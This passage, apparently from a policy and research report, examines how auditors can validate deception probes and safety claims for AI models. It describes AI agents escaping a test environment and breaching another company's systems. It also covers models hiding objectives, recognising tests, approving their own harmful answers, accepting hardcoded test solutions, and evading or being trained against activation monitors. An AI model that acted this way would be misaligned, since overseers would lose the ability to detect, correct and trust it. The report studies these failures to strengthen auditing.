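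The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), which sets out the Code's terms, gives activations as an example of adequate access but omits the words "as appropriate". Under the Code's full text, a developer could argue that a particular evaluation doesn't call for activations, and it must also weigh the security risk of providing them. Charnock and colleagues point out that "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. In their interpretation, which is not part of the Code, these standards correspond to AL1, AL2 and AL3. If they are right, a developer could meet the lowest standard without providing activations.

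The Code also doesn't name internal metrics such as probes, learned features or similarity scores as evidence. Its examples of evaluation methods include question sets, benchmarks, red-teaming, studies of how much a model helps people, and model organisms. These are only examples, so a developer may still submit a probe result. The Code's general standards for evaluations would then apply, and several of them address problems from earlier sections.

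One such standard is reproducibility, which the European Commission's Code defines as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. This report calls that repeatability, so the developer's 0.97 could meet the standard without being valid. The Code has a separate, more demanding requirement for "internal validity", which includes, for example, controlling for confounding variables, keeping test data out of training, and rerunning an evaluation under different conditions. "External validity" means the results are a good guide to behaviour outside the test.

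The developer must also report all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risk, arguably including those from the other 63 probes. For each relevant evaluation, it must supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. These samples would let a regulator see what the test looked like, but nobody could recompute a probe score from them without the model.

The Code gives similarity scores no stated role, even when a developer claims that a new model is as safe as an earlier one. For that claim, the Code requires that the new model have no materially different risk scenario, that its benchmark scores be no higher, and that there be no known difference between the models that would materially increase the risk. A CKA of 0.99 doesn't establish any of these.

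After a model's release, developers must still give outside evaluators free access, but on narrower terms. The Code lists the most capable version on the market, its chains of thought, and the version with the fewest safety mitigations, but not activations. An evaluator who trained a probe before release might therefore be unable to apply it to transcripts from later use unless the developer agreed to run it.

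### An investigation without the model

Recent practice in the United States has been more restrictive than either proposal. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated under terms described in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

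Investigators on these terms could have read existing logs, but they couldn't have recorded the main model's activations on a transcript of their own or repeated a measurement after a suspicious result. The incident didn't trigger mandatory reporting under California's SB 53, which covers only narrowly defined critical safety incidents. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, proposes audit requirements for developers of frontier AI.

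### How much access three audit tasks need

Laws and contracts have to specify a level of access for auditors, but there has been little evidence about how much each level helps. Goyal and colleagues measured this by simulating auditors with different amounts of three resources: access to the model's layers, data (the number of queries or transcripts), and compute (the size of the auditor's probe). They ran every combination 64 times, using eight seeds for the probe's training and eight for everything else, such as the sample of transcripts.

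One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with known gaps and gave the auditor 4 to 100 queries. With a reasonably large probe, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. Access to internal layers reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is expected, because the gap is defined by the model's outputs and the auditor mainly needs enough of them.

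Access mattered much more for detecting manipulated answers. For example, when an auditor asks how a credit model rates one applicant, the developer might secretly return the model's response to a similar applicant with the opposite result. Goyal and colleagues simulated this kind of manipulation with 1,500 small classifiers. Auditors who saw only the yes-or-no prediction had an AUROC of about 0.50, which is chance level, however much data or compute they had. The raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the first layer 0.05. The first layer probably helps because it retains details of the input that later layers discard.

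Even with these gains, the average AUROC is only about 0.69, though that average includes auditors with very little data. The simulated developer also used a fairly simple deception, passing on the real activations for the substituted applicant, so the auditor only had to notice that they didn't match the query. Goyal and colleagues argue that faking activations in several layers is harder than changing an answer, which seems right, but their experiment didn't test a developer who tried this.

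### Lie detection with and without activations

The lie-detection task used four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Goyal and colleagues took transcripts from Liars' Bench in which the system prompt instructs the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. Goyal and colleagues kept each statement entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data, so a probe couldn't score well by memorizing statements.

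The auditor first received the text of the question and reply, then a summary of the reply's token probabilities, then hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output. Adding that layer raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. The table gives average AUROCs. The weakest auditor's figure is calculated from the reported gain of about 0.17.

| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
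|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

An auditor with access to one hidden layer and 100 transcripts did slightly better than an auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger made little difference, adding at most 0.035.

The benefit also depended on the model. With only the text of the reply, AUROC was 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma, so full access added 0.21 on Mistral but only 0.08 on Gemma. Mistral was also unusual in that deeper layers kept improving the result and more data could make up for missing layers. One layer was enough for Llama and Qwen, but a rule that gave every auditor only one layer would have made an audit of Mistral somewhat less accurate.

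The study's contour plots, which show how one resource can replace another, overstate performance because they use the best of the 64 runs on the test data. The best of the developer's 64 probes overstated performance for the same reason. The line plots are safer to rely on because they show the mean of the runs.

Goyal and colleagues didn't show the probe the system prompt, but they suggest that what it learned from the hidden layer may partly reflect that prompt. If so, some of the 0.13 gain comes from information that an auditor could read in the system prompt, which the EU Code lists among the things evaluators should receive.

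### Access and unfamiliar lies

Tests on other kinds of lies support this suspicion. With all the layers and the most data, the probes' average AUROC was 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on and 0.67 on three new kinds. The kinds were:

- denying knowledge of an answer to a user who has stated a harmful intent
- choosing a different answer from the one the model gives under neutral conditions, again under pressure from possible harm
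- claiming the opposite of an established self-description, in a game where the model tries to convince someone

On Llama, AUROC fell by 0.18 on the convincing game, in which the system prompt can also tell the model to lie. It fell by 0.49 on the changed answers, to 0.49, which is no better than guessing. On Mistral, AUROC for that kind of lie was 0.47.

More resources sometimes made these results worse. On the changed answers, AUROC was highest when the auditor had only the text and the summary of token probabilities, and it fell as the auditor gained access to hidden layers. More training transcripts also lowered performance on new lies at every hidden layer, by 0.015 to 0.028 on average, although they helped in two cases. The decline began after about 560 transcripts, while performance on the familiar kind of lie was still improving. A larger probe raised AUROC on new lies slightly, by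 0.030.

Goyal and colleagues think the probes overfit. A hidden layer can contain much more information specific to one kind of lie than a summary of eight numbers can, and more examples of that kind train the probe to use that information. An auditor who tested only on instructed lies would see AUROC rise with each increase in access and data, and could wrongly conclude that the probe was getting better at detecting lies in general. Extra transcripts are therefore more useful if they cover more kinds of lies.

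The study's conclusion is that regulators should specify access, data and compute together for each type of audit. That is sensible, but regulators shouldn't write the study's exact trade-offs into a rule, because the fairness and manipulation results come from classifiers with five inputs and the lie-detection results come from benchmark transcripts rather than real use. A different method of analysis might also get more out of the same resources, so the results are lower bounds on what an auditor could achieve.

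### The hidden-objective game

In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game in which teams of people with different levels of access looked for a hidden objective in a language model. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the team limited to an API did not.

People often cite this game in favour of white-box access, and it is good evidence that an auditor may need more than an API. It is weaker evidence for internal metrics, because the successful team had access to the training data as well as the model's internals. If a developer teaches a model an objective through documents or example conversations, an auditor who can search them may find the objective without examining any activations.

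To separate the two advantages, researchers would need to compare teams with only the weights, only the training data, both, and neither. They would need several teams of each type, since one team may be more skilled or luckier than another. Until someone does this, an auditor negotiating with a developer has good reason to ask for relevant training data as well as activations, and the EU Code gives some support for both requests.

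Goyal and colleagues also cite a study by Parrack and colleagues, in which deception probes that used activations only weakly outperformed methods that did not. In tests on hidden goals by Hollinsworth and colleagues, asking the model whether it had been truthful worked about as well as the probe. An auditor should therefore always compare an internal metric with the best result from transcripts and direct questions. A probe with an AUROC of 0.97 adds little if a careful reader of the same transcripts reaches 0.96, unless the probe is cheaper or catches different cases.

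### What happens when internal evidence reaches a report

Even accurate internal evidence can mislead if the person or program writing the audit report uses it incorrectly. AuditBench, a recent benchmark, evaluates how well white-box tools work for auditors. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) instead studies the reports.

Yoo selected 60 passages from laws and policy documents about AI and used a small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, as the auditor. For each passage, the auditor had to identify the issues, cite evidence and state its confidence. It wrote ten reports on each passage, 600 in all, and only the supporting evidence changed. For some reports it received surface evidence, which was selected quotations from the passage and notes on the issues. For others it received internal evidence about how another small model, Gemma 2 2B, processed the passage, such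 as labelled SAE features and the words that its intermediate layers pointed towards. A hybrid package contained both.

Human reviewers first wrote their own analysis of each passage without seeing the reports, then scored 240 of the reports from 1 to 5. The grounding score measures whether a report ties its main claims to specific text in the passage. The misuse score covers overinterpreting evidence or citing irrelevant evidence, so lower is better.

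| Evidence supplied | Correctness | Grounding | Usefulness | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Hybrid | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |

Internal evidence barely changed correctness, because the auditor could always read the passage. Grounding was worse with internal evidence than with surface evidence in 53 of the 60 cases, although the internal-evidence reports looked better documented, averaging 10.1 citations compared with 3.9.

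The hybrid package scored highest on usefulness, but Yoo doesn't treat this as proof that internal evidence helped. The package averaged about 23 items, compared with about 3 in the surface package, so the gain could come from the greater volume or variety. Misuse was also higher with the hybrid package than with the surface package in all 60 cases.

### The shuffled control

Yoo's most useful test for auditors was a control that kept the format of the internal evidence but took its content from a different case. An auditor checking the evidence should have cited much less of it. Instead, Qwen cited 9.7 items per report, almost as many as with the correct evidence. It cited 95.9% of the available SAE features, compared with 93.2% when they came from the right case.

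Reviewers gave 39 of the 60 reports with shuffled evidence at least 4 for both correctness and misuse. These reports were largely right about the passage but cited internal evidence unrelated to it. In the terms of ISA 500, they had plenty of evidence, but it was not relevant. Only three of the 39 warned that some of the evidence was weak. Someone who checked only the conclusions would have approved most of these reports and might have credited the internal evidence for the conclusions.

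Yoo also used patching on small multiple-choice tasks to test which of Gemma's activations affected its answers. For questions about whether a clause obliges or permits something, patching had a clear effect only at the last token of the prompt, in layers 7 and 8, and that effect disappeared when Yoo changed the prompt's framing. For questions about who holds authority, no location passed the test. The reports freely cited easy-to-read feature labels, but the causal evidence was narrow and fragile.

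The experiment isn't a fair test of internal evidence in general. The right answer was always in the passage, so activations from another model could add little. An auditor looking for deception may have no text that settles the question. The surface package also included quotations from the passage, which gave it an advantage on grounding. The auditor was a 7-billion-parameter model, which is weak by the standards of 2026. A human expert or a much stronger model might have noticed that the features didn't fit the case.

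The shuffled control is worth copying whoever the auditor is. Before relying on a report that cites probe scores or features, an audit firm can give the same auditor a package with scores from other transcripts and check whether the conclusions change. If the auditor in the running example reaches the same opinion with those scores, the developer's 0.97 did not affect that opinion.

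## From a reliable score to a safety claim

Suppose the developer's probe has passed every test so far. Its score repeats and holds up under new seeds and samples, and the test set contains only confirmed lies and confirmed honest answers, so the 0.97 measures how well the probe tells lies from honest answers on that set. The developer wants to conclude that its model does not deceive users and is therefore safe to use. Reaching that conclusion takes three steps, each with its own assumptions.

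| Step | What has to be true | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| From the score to lying on the tested inputs | The probe responds to lying, and its threshold suits these transcripts | The probe detects an instruction to lie |
| From the tested inputs to real use | Lies in real use resemble the tested ones, and the model acts the same outside tests | Users meet a kind of lie that the test set lacks |
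| From little deception to little harm | The serious harms all involve deception, or other safeguards cover the rest | The model openly carries out a dangerous request |

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that regulators should make developers state and justify assumptions like these. The assumptions they name include that the threat modelling is comprehensive, that the test tasks are valid proxies for real ones, and that the testers have drawn out what the model can do. They think developers can't currently justify many of them well. In the example, incomplete threat modelling would break the last step, and poor proxies would break the middle one. Weak elicitation also affects the middle step, because testing whether a probe catches a certain kind of lie requires first getting a model to tell one.

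The middle step is also weaker if models can tell when they are being tested. Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests models for scheming (covertly working against their developers' intentions), warns that this awareness undermines the value of evaluations as evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, among others, have speculated in their written reasoning that they were in a test, and Apollo expects more capable models to be better at concealing this awareness. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test tells no lies for the probe to detect, so low scores in that test are poor evidence about real use.

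### Ninety-five true alarms among ten thousand

Take a probe with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and a model that gives one deceptive response in 10,000. A million responses then produce these results on average:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Honest | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Under 1% of the alarms are right (95 of 10,094). In general, if p is the share of responses that are deceptive, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, the share of correct alarms is

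precision = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p)).

The probe is still useful. About one flagged response in 106 is deceptive, compared with one in 10,000 overall and only about five in a million among unflagged responses. But someone has to read the flagged responses, and if the developer's staff can read 500, chosen at random, they should expect to find about five of the original 100 deceptive responses. Reading the highest-scoring responses first would help if deceptive responses tend to score higher than false alarms.

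The false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 for half of the alarms to be right. Even showing with 95% confidence that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 honest transcripts with no false alarms. Zhang and colleagues had 295 honest transcripts for their falsification probe.

A recall of 95% may also be optimistic. Cooney and colleagues' corrected figure for the best-known deception probe was 73.2%. At that recall, a probe would miss 27 of 100 deceptive responses instead of five, with the same number of false alarms.

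### Twenty out of twenty

Suppose the developer's probe caught all 20 lies in a test. A probe with true recall r would do that with probability r²⁰, if the lies are independent. The 95% lower bound is the recall at which this probability is 5%:

r = 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.86.

So a probe that misses one lie in seven could still produce the perfect result. If the probe had missed one of the 20, the bound would fall to 78%. Establishing a recall of at least 95% takes 59 lies without a miss, and establishing 99% takes 299. These numbers assume that each lie is a separate test. Twenty rewordings of one scenario might give little more information than a single lie.

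The bound applies only to the kinds of lie in the sample. Suppose that a share q of the deception in real use is of another kind, and that the probe's recall is r₁ on the sampled kind and r₂ on the other. Its overall recall is

(1 − q)·r₁ + q·r₂.

If q is one half and r₁ is 95%, overall recall could be anywhere from 47.5% to 97.5%, depending on r₂. Testing the probe on another thousand lies of the sampled kind would make r₁ more precise but leave this range almost as wide. r₂ could realistically be low, given how badly probes did on unfamiliar lies in Goyal and colleagues' tests.

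The false-positive rate has the same limitation. Suppose the developer measured 1% on customer-service conversations, but 5% of the million responses are fiction and the probe flags 20% of those. The fiction would produce 10,000 false alarms, roughly doubling the total. In both cases, the developer can address the problem by collecting examples of the missing kind. That isn't possible for a kind of deception nobody has thought of, so a developer should state its recall for named kinds of lie rather than for deception in general.

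### Claims of absence

The developer could try to check its claim without relying on the probe's recall, by reading responses the probe did not flag. If it reads 3,000 and finds no deception, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 0.1%. In the example, the true rate among unflagged responses is about five in a million, roughly 200 times lower than that bound. Reading 3,000 responses can rule out frequent deception, but the developer would have to read about 600,000 to confirm a rate this low.

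A claim that a model has no hidden objective is even harder to support, because the objective may not show in any response the auditor reads. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that behavioural tests can't establish such a claim. A model that hides an objective whenever someone tests it produces the same record as a model that never had one.

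Bayes' rule makes the argument precise. Let h be the auditor's probability, before the test, that the model has a hidden objective. Let r be the chance that the test raises an alarm if the model has one, and f the chance if it doesn't. After a test without an alarm, the probability is

h(1 − r) / (h(1 − r) + (1 − h)(1 − f)).

With h at 10% and f at 5%, the result depends heavily on r:

| Chance of an alarm if the objective exists | Probability of a hidden objective after no alarm |
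|---|---|
| 86% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 5.5% |
| 5% | 10% |

The last row is Seth and Sankarapu's case. If the model conceals its objective perfectly, r equals f for any behavioural test, and the auditor learns nothing from a pass, however many transcripts the test includes. But if the model sometimes reveals its objective, r is above f and a pass lowers the probability. So their argument shows that behavioural tests can't verify the absence of a perfectly concealed objective, which is weaker than showing that the tests provide no evidence. They restrict the argument to claims such as the absence of hidden objectives or deception, and accept behavioural tests for narrower properties such as bias or the limits of a specific capability.

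Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't reproducibly check it under comparable conditions, or if the structure of the evidence doesn't support inferring the claim from it. A fragile claim may still be true. They use "fragile assurance" to mean treating such claims as better supported than they are.

To measure their "audit gap", they estimate the level of access that each law or guideline's accepted evidence implicitly requires and compare it with the level that independent evaluators routinely get. The levels run from reading a model's outputs, through documentation and partial internal access, to full access and then arrangements involving a state. They inventory 21 instruments and examine seven closely. They judge that existing proposals for structured access could close the gap under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, but that the tools now deployed could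 not close the gap under California's SB 53. Singapore's AI Verify has the smallest gap, but none of the seven gives evaluators enough access for all the claims it covers.

Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that these ratings involve judgement, and they checked only four of the 21 instruments against the primary legal text. A developer may also be able to satisfy a law with documents alone. In that case, the developer has done nothing illegal, but there is a gap between the law's aims and what anyone can verify.

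### Whether probes escape the same objection

Probes avoid part of this problem because activations can differ where the text doesn't, so r need not equal f. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe could tell a lie from a true denial in the same words. An auditor who read only the denials could not have told them apart, which is the case in the last row of the table.

However, the auditor can use one of the better rows only if they know r for the kind of hidden objective the audited model might have. Researchers estimate r on models whose objective they planted or confirmed by another method. An objective that arose by accident in ordinary training, and that the model never mentions, could be represented differently inside the model. Nobody has measured r for that case, and the lower bound from 20 planted objectives does not apply to it.

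A probe result can also be fragile by Seth and Sankarapu's own definition. An auditor with enough access could rerun the developer's probe and get 0.97 every time, which would meet their reproducibility condition. The result would still fail their inference condition if the developer offered it as proof that the model has no hidden objective. They call this "mechanistic fragile assurance" and consider it the strongest objection to their proposal, which is to add internal evidence to the access that developers already grant voluntarily. They respond by requiring three kinds of evidence to agree: a probe, a patching result, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. If a trial shows that others can't reproduce such evidence, Seth and Sankarapu would have governments narrow the claims that developers must substantiate.

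We would learn less about hidden objectives from the trial they outline than their argument requires. The trial is limited to claims that an evaluator can judge true or false using a held-out set of prompts, such as that the model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons. That claim is about observable behaviour, so an auditor could test it with prompts alone. The trial also requires the probe to have an AUROC of at least 0.95, but a probe can reach that and still catch no lies at a 1% false-positive rate.

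Seth and Sankarapu say they would revise their position substantially if trials showed that internal evidence separates well-behaved models from sophisticated misaligned ones no better than good behavioural tests do. One result already suggests this may be so. On Hollinsworth and colleagues' model organisms, asking the model directly whether it had been truthful worked about as well as the probe. But those organisms gave revealing answers, and a model trained more thoroughly to conceal its objective might not.

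### The case for white-box tools and the case for caution

*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (FAR.AI deception team, 2026) makes a strong argument for probes. A model could learn to answer "No" by reflex when asked whether it is misaligned. But a model that lies only when it expects to get away with it, or invents plausible excuses for suspicious behaviour, has to keep track of the truth it is hiding. It probably needs a strong and consistent internal representation of that truth and of the fact that it is deceiving someone, and a detector could in principle read both.

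A monitor that reads only text has to be capable enough to follow what the audited model is doing, but a model that capable may not be trustworthy itself. FAR.AI demonstrated this risk with a model that judged safety accurately on nearly all transcripts but approved its own answers when they helped with biological weapons. A less capable monitor may be trustworthy but easy to fool. In another demonstration, a dubious justification persuaded Llama-3.1-8B to accept a program that merely hardcoded the answer to a test. A linear probe avoids both problems because it has no goals that could lead it to collude and can't be persuaded by an argument.

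The argument makes it likely that the information exists somewhere in a strategic deceiver's activations, but it doesn't show that a particular probe detects it. FAR.AI says that a probe may pick out the wrong representation and generalise poorly, perhaps worse than a language model with broad knowledge of the world. It also says that deploying an untrusted model with lie detection as the only safeguard is risky.

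Some interpretability researchers don't expect internal or behavioural methods to detect deception in highly advanced systems with high reliability, say 99.9%. Interpretability tools make errors when they reconstruct activations, and there is no independent record of what a model is computing to check them against. Proving that a model contains no mechanism for deception seems especially hard, since it isn't clear whether explaining 90% or even 99% of the model would be enough. People who turn to interpretability because behavioural tests are flawed may be holding the two approaches to different standards. These researchers still favour using probes, which take little compute and may catch some cases that other methods miss. For example, a probe could screen every response and pass the suspicious ones to a slower check.

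A more sceptical argument is that a deception probe only moves the work of understanding the model from building the tool to validating it, which in an audit often means from the developer to the auditor. A developer can train a probe in an afternoon without knowing how the model represents lying. Validating the probe does require understanding the model, because someone has to establish which test transcripts contain real lies, whether model organisms misbehave for the intended reasons, and what scores harmless models produce. Those scores may vary with the length and style of the models' answers.

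How hard a probe is to validate depends on the property it is meant to detect. A person can usually recognise a jailbreak from the text, so a developer can label thousands of examples and validate a jailbreak probe without any theory of the model's internals. But labelling concealed deception requires knowing what the model believes. The sceptical argument is therefore strongest against the claim in the running example. It is much weaker against using the same probe to choose which conversations to read, because reviewers then check each alarm against other evidence.

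### When the metric becomes a training target

If the developer trains the model to lower its probe scores, rather than only measuring it, the same scores mean something else. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares two ways of doing this training. At each step, the model wrote answers, probes scored the activations for those answers, and training adjusted the model's weights to lower the scores. A penalty kept the model's answers to ordinary requests close to those of the original model. The researchers kept the probes frozen in one condition and, in the other, updated them after every training step to keep up with the changing activations.

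The harmfulness experiments used a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed and a Mistral model that had never learned to refuse. With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero, meaning the activations had moved past the threshold to the harmless side by a margin. But the models kept complying with harmful requests, and their harmfulness on 100 test requests, scored from 0 to 1 by another model, stayed above 0.40. With updated probes, harmful compliance fell substantially.

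Updated probes also made Qwen3-14B more honest. On 100 prompts from MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, its honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. The researchers reported the checkpoint with the highest honesty score among those that kept at least 95% of the model's general ability. This selection somewhat inflates the scores, but it is unlikely to explain the largest gain, 0.28.

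New probes fitted after training detected dishonesty with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 and harmfulness with 0.85 to 0.90, about as well as on the original models. The researchers take this as evidence that training against probes need not destroy an auditor's ability to monitor a model. That is encouraging, but the main dishonesty figures come from stored examples of instructed lies, the kind that probes detect most easily. They show that the trained model still represents the difference between those examples, but not that a probe would catch any lies the model still tells without being instructed to.

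Lower probe scores also don't determine what the model does instead. When asked how to make a bomb, one trained model interpreted "bomb" as slang for a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. The selected models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests, and many of their answers, especially Mistral's, were incoherent. In the honesty experiments, the answers stayed coherent.

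A model can also be deliberately trained so that monitors of its activations fail. The auditor should therefore ask whether the developer used the probe, or one fitted to similar data, at any point in training. If so, a low score from that probe is mainly evidence that training achieved its target. A newly fitted probe is a better check. In the frozen condition, new probes could still detect harmfulness after the old ones had stopped detecting it.

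A developer can make a metric less informative without training on it, by using it to choose which model to release. Suppose a training method gives 10 of 100 candidate models a hidden objective, and a probe with no false alarms detects five of them. If the developer discards those five and releases one of the other 95, the risk that the released model has a hidden objective falls from 10% to 5.3%. But the probe has already missed the five hidden objectives that remain, so the developer can't cite a low score on the released model as further evidence. Apollo Research describes a similar pressure during training, where misbehaviour that helps with a task and escapes detection earns the reward without the penalty.

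FAR.AI is more optimistic about ordinary reinforcement learning, in which no probe score enters the reward. It argues that such training puts more pressure on outputs than on activations, and that a model can't easily suppress representations it needs to perform its tasks. This is a reason to keep some probes out of training entirely, so that the auditor has measurements nobody has optimised against.

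### When two signals count as independent

The argument that probes add something to other methods depends on the methods failing in different cases. Suppose a probe and a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning each miss 10% of lies. If their misses are independent, both miss the same lie only 1% of the time. In general, for two detectors with the same miss rate m, the chance that both miss is

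m² + φ·m(1 − m)

where φ is the correlation between their misses. At a correlation of 0.5, the figure rises to 5.5%.

The auditor has to measure the correlation among lies only. Across a mixed set of lies and honest answers, any two useful detectors will often agree because both respond to lying. To assess false alarms, the auditor should repeat the calculation among honest answers.

A small test can't show that the two detectors rarely miss the same lie. If both missed the same 5.5% of lies, a test of 20 lies would still have a 32% chance of containing no joint miss. To show that the joint miss rate is below 2%, the auditor needs to test 149 lies and find that at least one detector catches each of them.

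Independence matters just as much when a second detector checks the alarms. Of the 10,094 alarms in the example, 95 are true. If the reasoning monitor reviews them with 90% recall and an independent 1% false-positive rate, about 86 true alarms and 100 false ones remain, so nearly half are true. But if both detectors tend to flag stories in which a character lies, the monitor might uphold half of the probe's false alarms. About 5,000 false alarms would then remain, and under 2% of the remaining alarms would be true. In both cases, requiring the detectors to agree raises the number of missed lies from five to about 14.

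Two detectors are likely to fail on the same cases if they were trained on the same transcripts or labels. This can happen even when they take different inputs, as a probe and a reasoning monitor do. If the developer labelled the probe's training data by reading the model's reasoning, the probe may miss what the monitor misses, since both depend on the model having written down its plans.

The three kinds of evidence that Seth and Sankarapu propose are less independent than described. The comparison before and after training may track the same direction that the probe uses, and a developer could run the patching test on the same dataset of prompts. If the harmful prompts in that dataset are also unusually formal, their formality could affect all three results. Applying three methods to one flawed dataset is a weaker check than applying two methods to datasets that different people collected.

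### Where a metric fits in a safety case

A safety case shows these dependencies by breaking the conclusion into claims and giving the evidence for each. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) sketches how a developer could argue that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe through scheming. In its summary of the paper, Apollo Research noted that such cases would need interpretability if models became able to scheme without leaving legible reasoning, and that nobody had shown any existing technique to be robust enough to support one.

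Apollo Research returned to the subject in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (October 2026), which holds that every safety case must make four claims, and that evaluators need persistent, deep access to verify them. In November, OpenAI engaged Apollo for a pilot assessment that also has four claims, listed by the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Here "subversion" means covertly working against the developer's intentions. A deception probe could help with some of these claims more than others:

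| Claim under assessment | What a probe could contribute | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not incentivise subversion | Scores from successive checkpoints, to show when a signal first appeared | Whether the rewards and data encouraged it |
| Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion | A list of tests in which the model may have lied without any sign in the text | Whether the model recognised the tests |
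| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | A way to choose which of millions of logs to read | Attempts that the probe missed |
| Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | A measured recall, with its lower bound, for named kinds of deception | Recall on kinds nobody has sampled |

A probe result most directly addresses the claim about detectability. It also supports the claim about internal use, because finding no attempts in the logs means little unless the developer could have detected them. If one probe supports both claims, a flaw in it weakens both, so the developer should state which claims would still be supported if the probe result turned out to be wrong.

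Confidence also falls when a conclusion depends on several claims. An auditor who is 95% confident in each of four claims may be only 80% confident that all four are true, if the possible errors don't overlap.

How well an outsider can check such claims depends on the terms of the pilot. Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months, with access to training checkpoints and records of flagged behaviour. It can publish its conclusions, but OpenAI may redact confidential evidence behind them. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a safety researcher who objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. A separate firm, Goodfire, will analyse the models' internals and publish findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety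 agreement with four firms*.

A safety case also goes out of date. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) says that we can't predict what the next generation of models will do from evaluations of current ones. Elsewhere, Apollo Research argues that testing the finished model won't be enough to assess the risk of scheming, and that third parties should also examine the training run.

The wording of a claim should reflect these limits. OpenAI says that the most useful evaluation reports specify the claim the test was designed to examine. After testing GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, Apollo Research wrote that it "did not find evidence" of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in the models it used for comparison. This resembles limited assurance under ISAE 3000, in which practitioners report only whether anything came to their attention. The developer in the running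 example could similarly report that, on a specified sample of conversations, a probe with a recall of at least 86% on instructed lies raised a certain number of alarms, and that its staff found no deception in the alarms they reviewed.

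## A test protocol an auditor could apply

The developer's claim that its model does not deceive users still rests on a probe with an AUROC of 0.97. An auditor can test this evidence using many steps from published proposals, but has to put them in order and fill some gaps. Most public guidance concerns benchmarks, which score a model's answers. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which introduces a draft from NIST, the US standards agency, says consistent practices for AI evaluation are only beginning to emerge. According to ExecutiveGov, the draft tells evaluators to report confidence intervals or standard errors and to avoid claims that go beyond the benchmark's scope. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, leaves out how to build an evaluation, how to interpret its results and how to test AI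 agents, and an auditor of a deception probe needs at least the first two.

### Write a claim that can fail

AUROC doesn't measure how often a model lies, so no AUROC could confirm or refute the developer's claim, although one confirmed lie would refute it. The auditor and the developer therefore need a claim they can test with the probe, for example that in English customer-service conversations with this checkpoint, the saved probe flags at least 80% of the lies the model tells without being told to, and at most 1% of honest answers.

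The parties should also agree which results would refute the claim. Suppose the auditor tests the detector on 100 independent lies. At the usual 5% error rate, catching 87 or more supports a recall above 80%, catching 72 or fewer refutes it, and anything in between is inconclusive. With 1,000 honest answers, four or fewer false alarms support a false alarm rate below 1%, and 16 or more refute it.

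It also has to be clear whether the claim covers only the tested transcripts or all transcripts like them. NIST's *New Report* (2026), on statistical models for evaluation, makes the same distinction for benchmarks, between "benchmark accuracy" on a fixed set of questions and "generalized accuracy" on all questions like them. Generalized accuracy has wider confidence intervals, because another sample of questions would have given another score. On one science benchmark, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The developer's 0.97 describes a fixed set of transcripts, but users will have other conversations, so the auditor needs an estimate that covers those too.

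If the developer only has examples of lies the model was instructed to tell, it can make the narrower claim that the probe flags a model working under deceptive instructions, which is how Kumar suggests using such probes.

### Fix the rules before seeing the results

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends pre-registration, writing down the questions, metrics and criteria for success before anyone knows the results. It also says auditors should be free to define their own metrics instead of only checking the company's. The auditor should record the probe's settings and threshold, the sample sizes, and the limits in the claim.

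The record also needs a rule for excluding cases. Suppose the probe catches 78 of 100 lies, which leaves the claim undecided. If a reviewer then discards 12 of the missed lies as "ambiguous", recall becomes 78 of 88, or 89%, and the claim passes. To prevent this, reviewers should settle every label before they see a probe score.

### Rerun the developer's result

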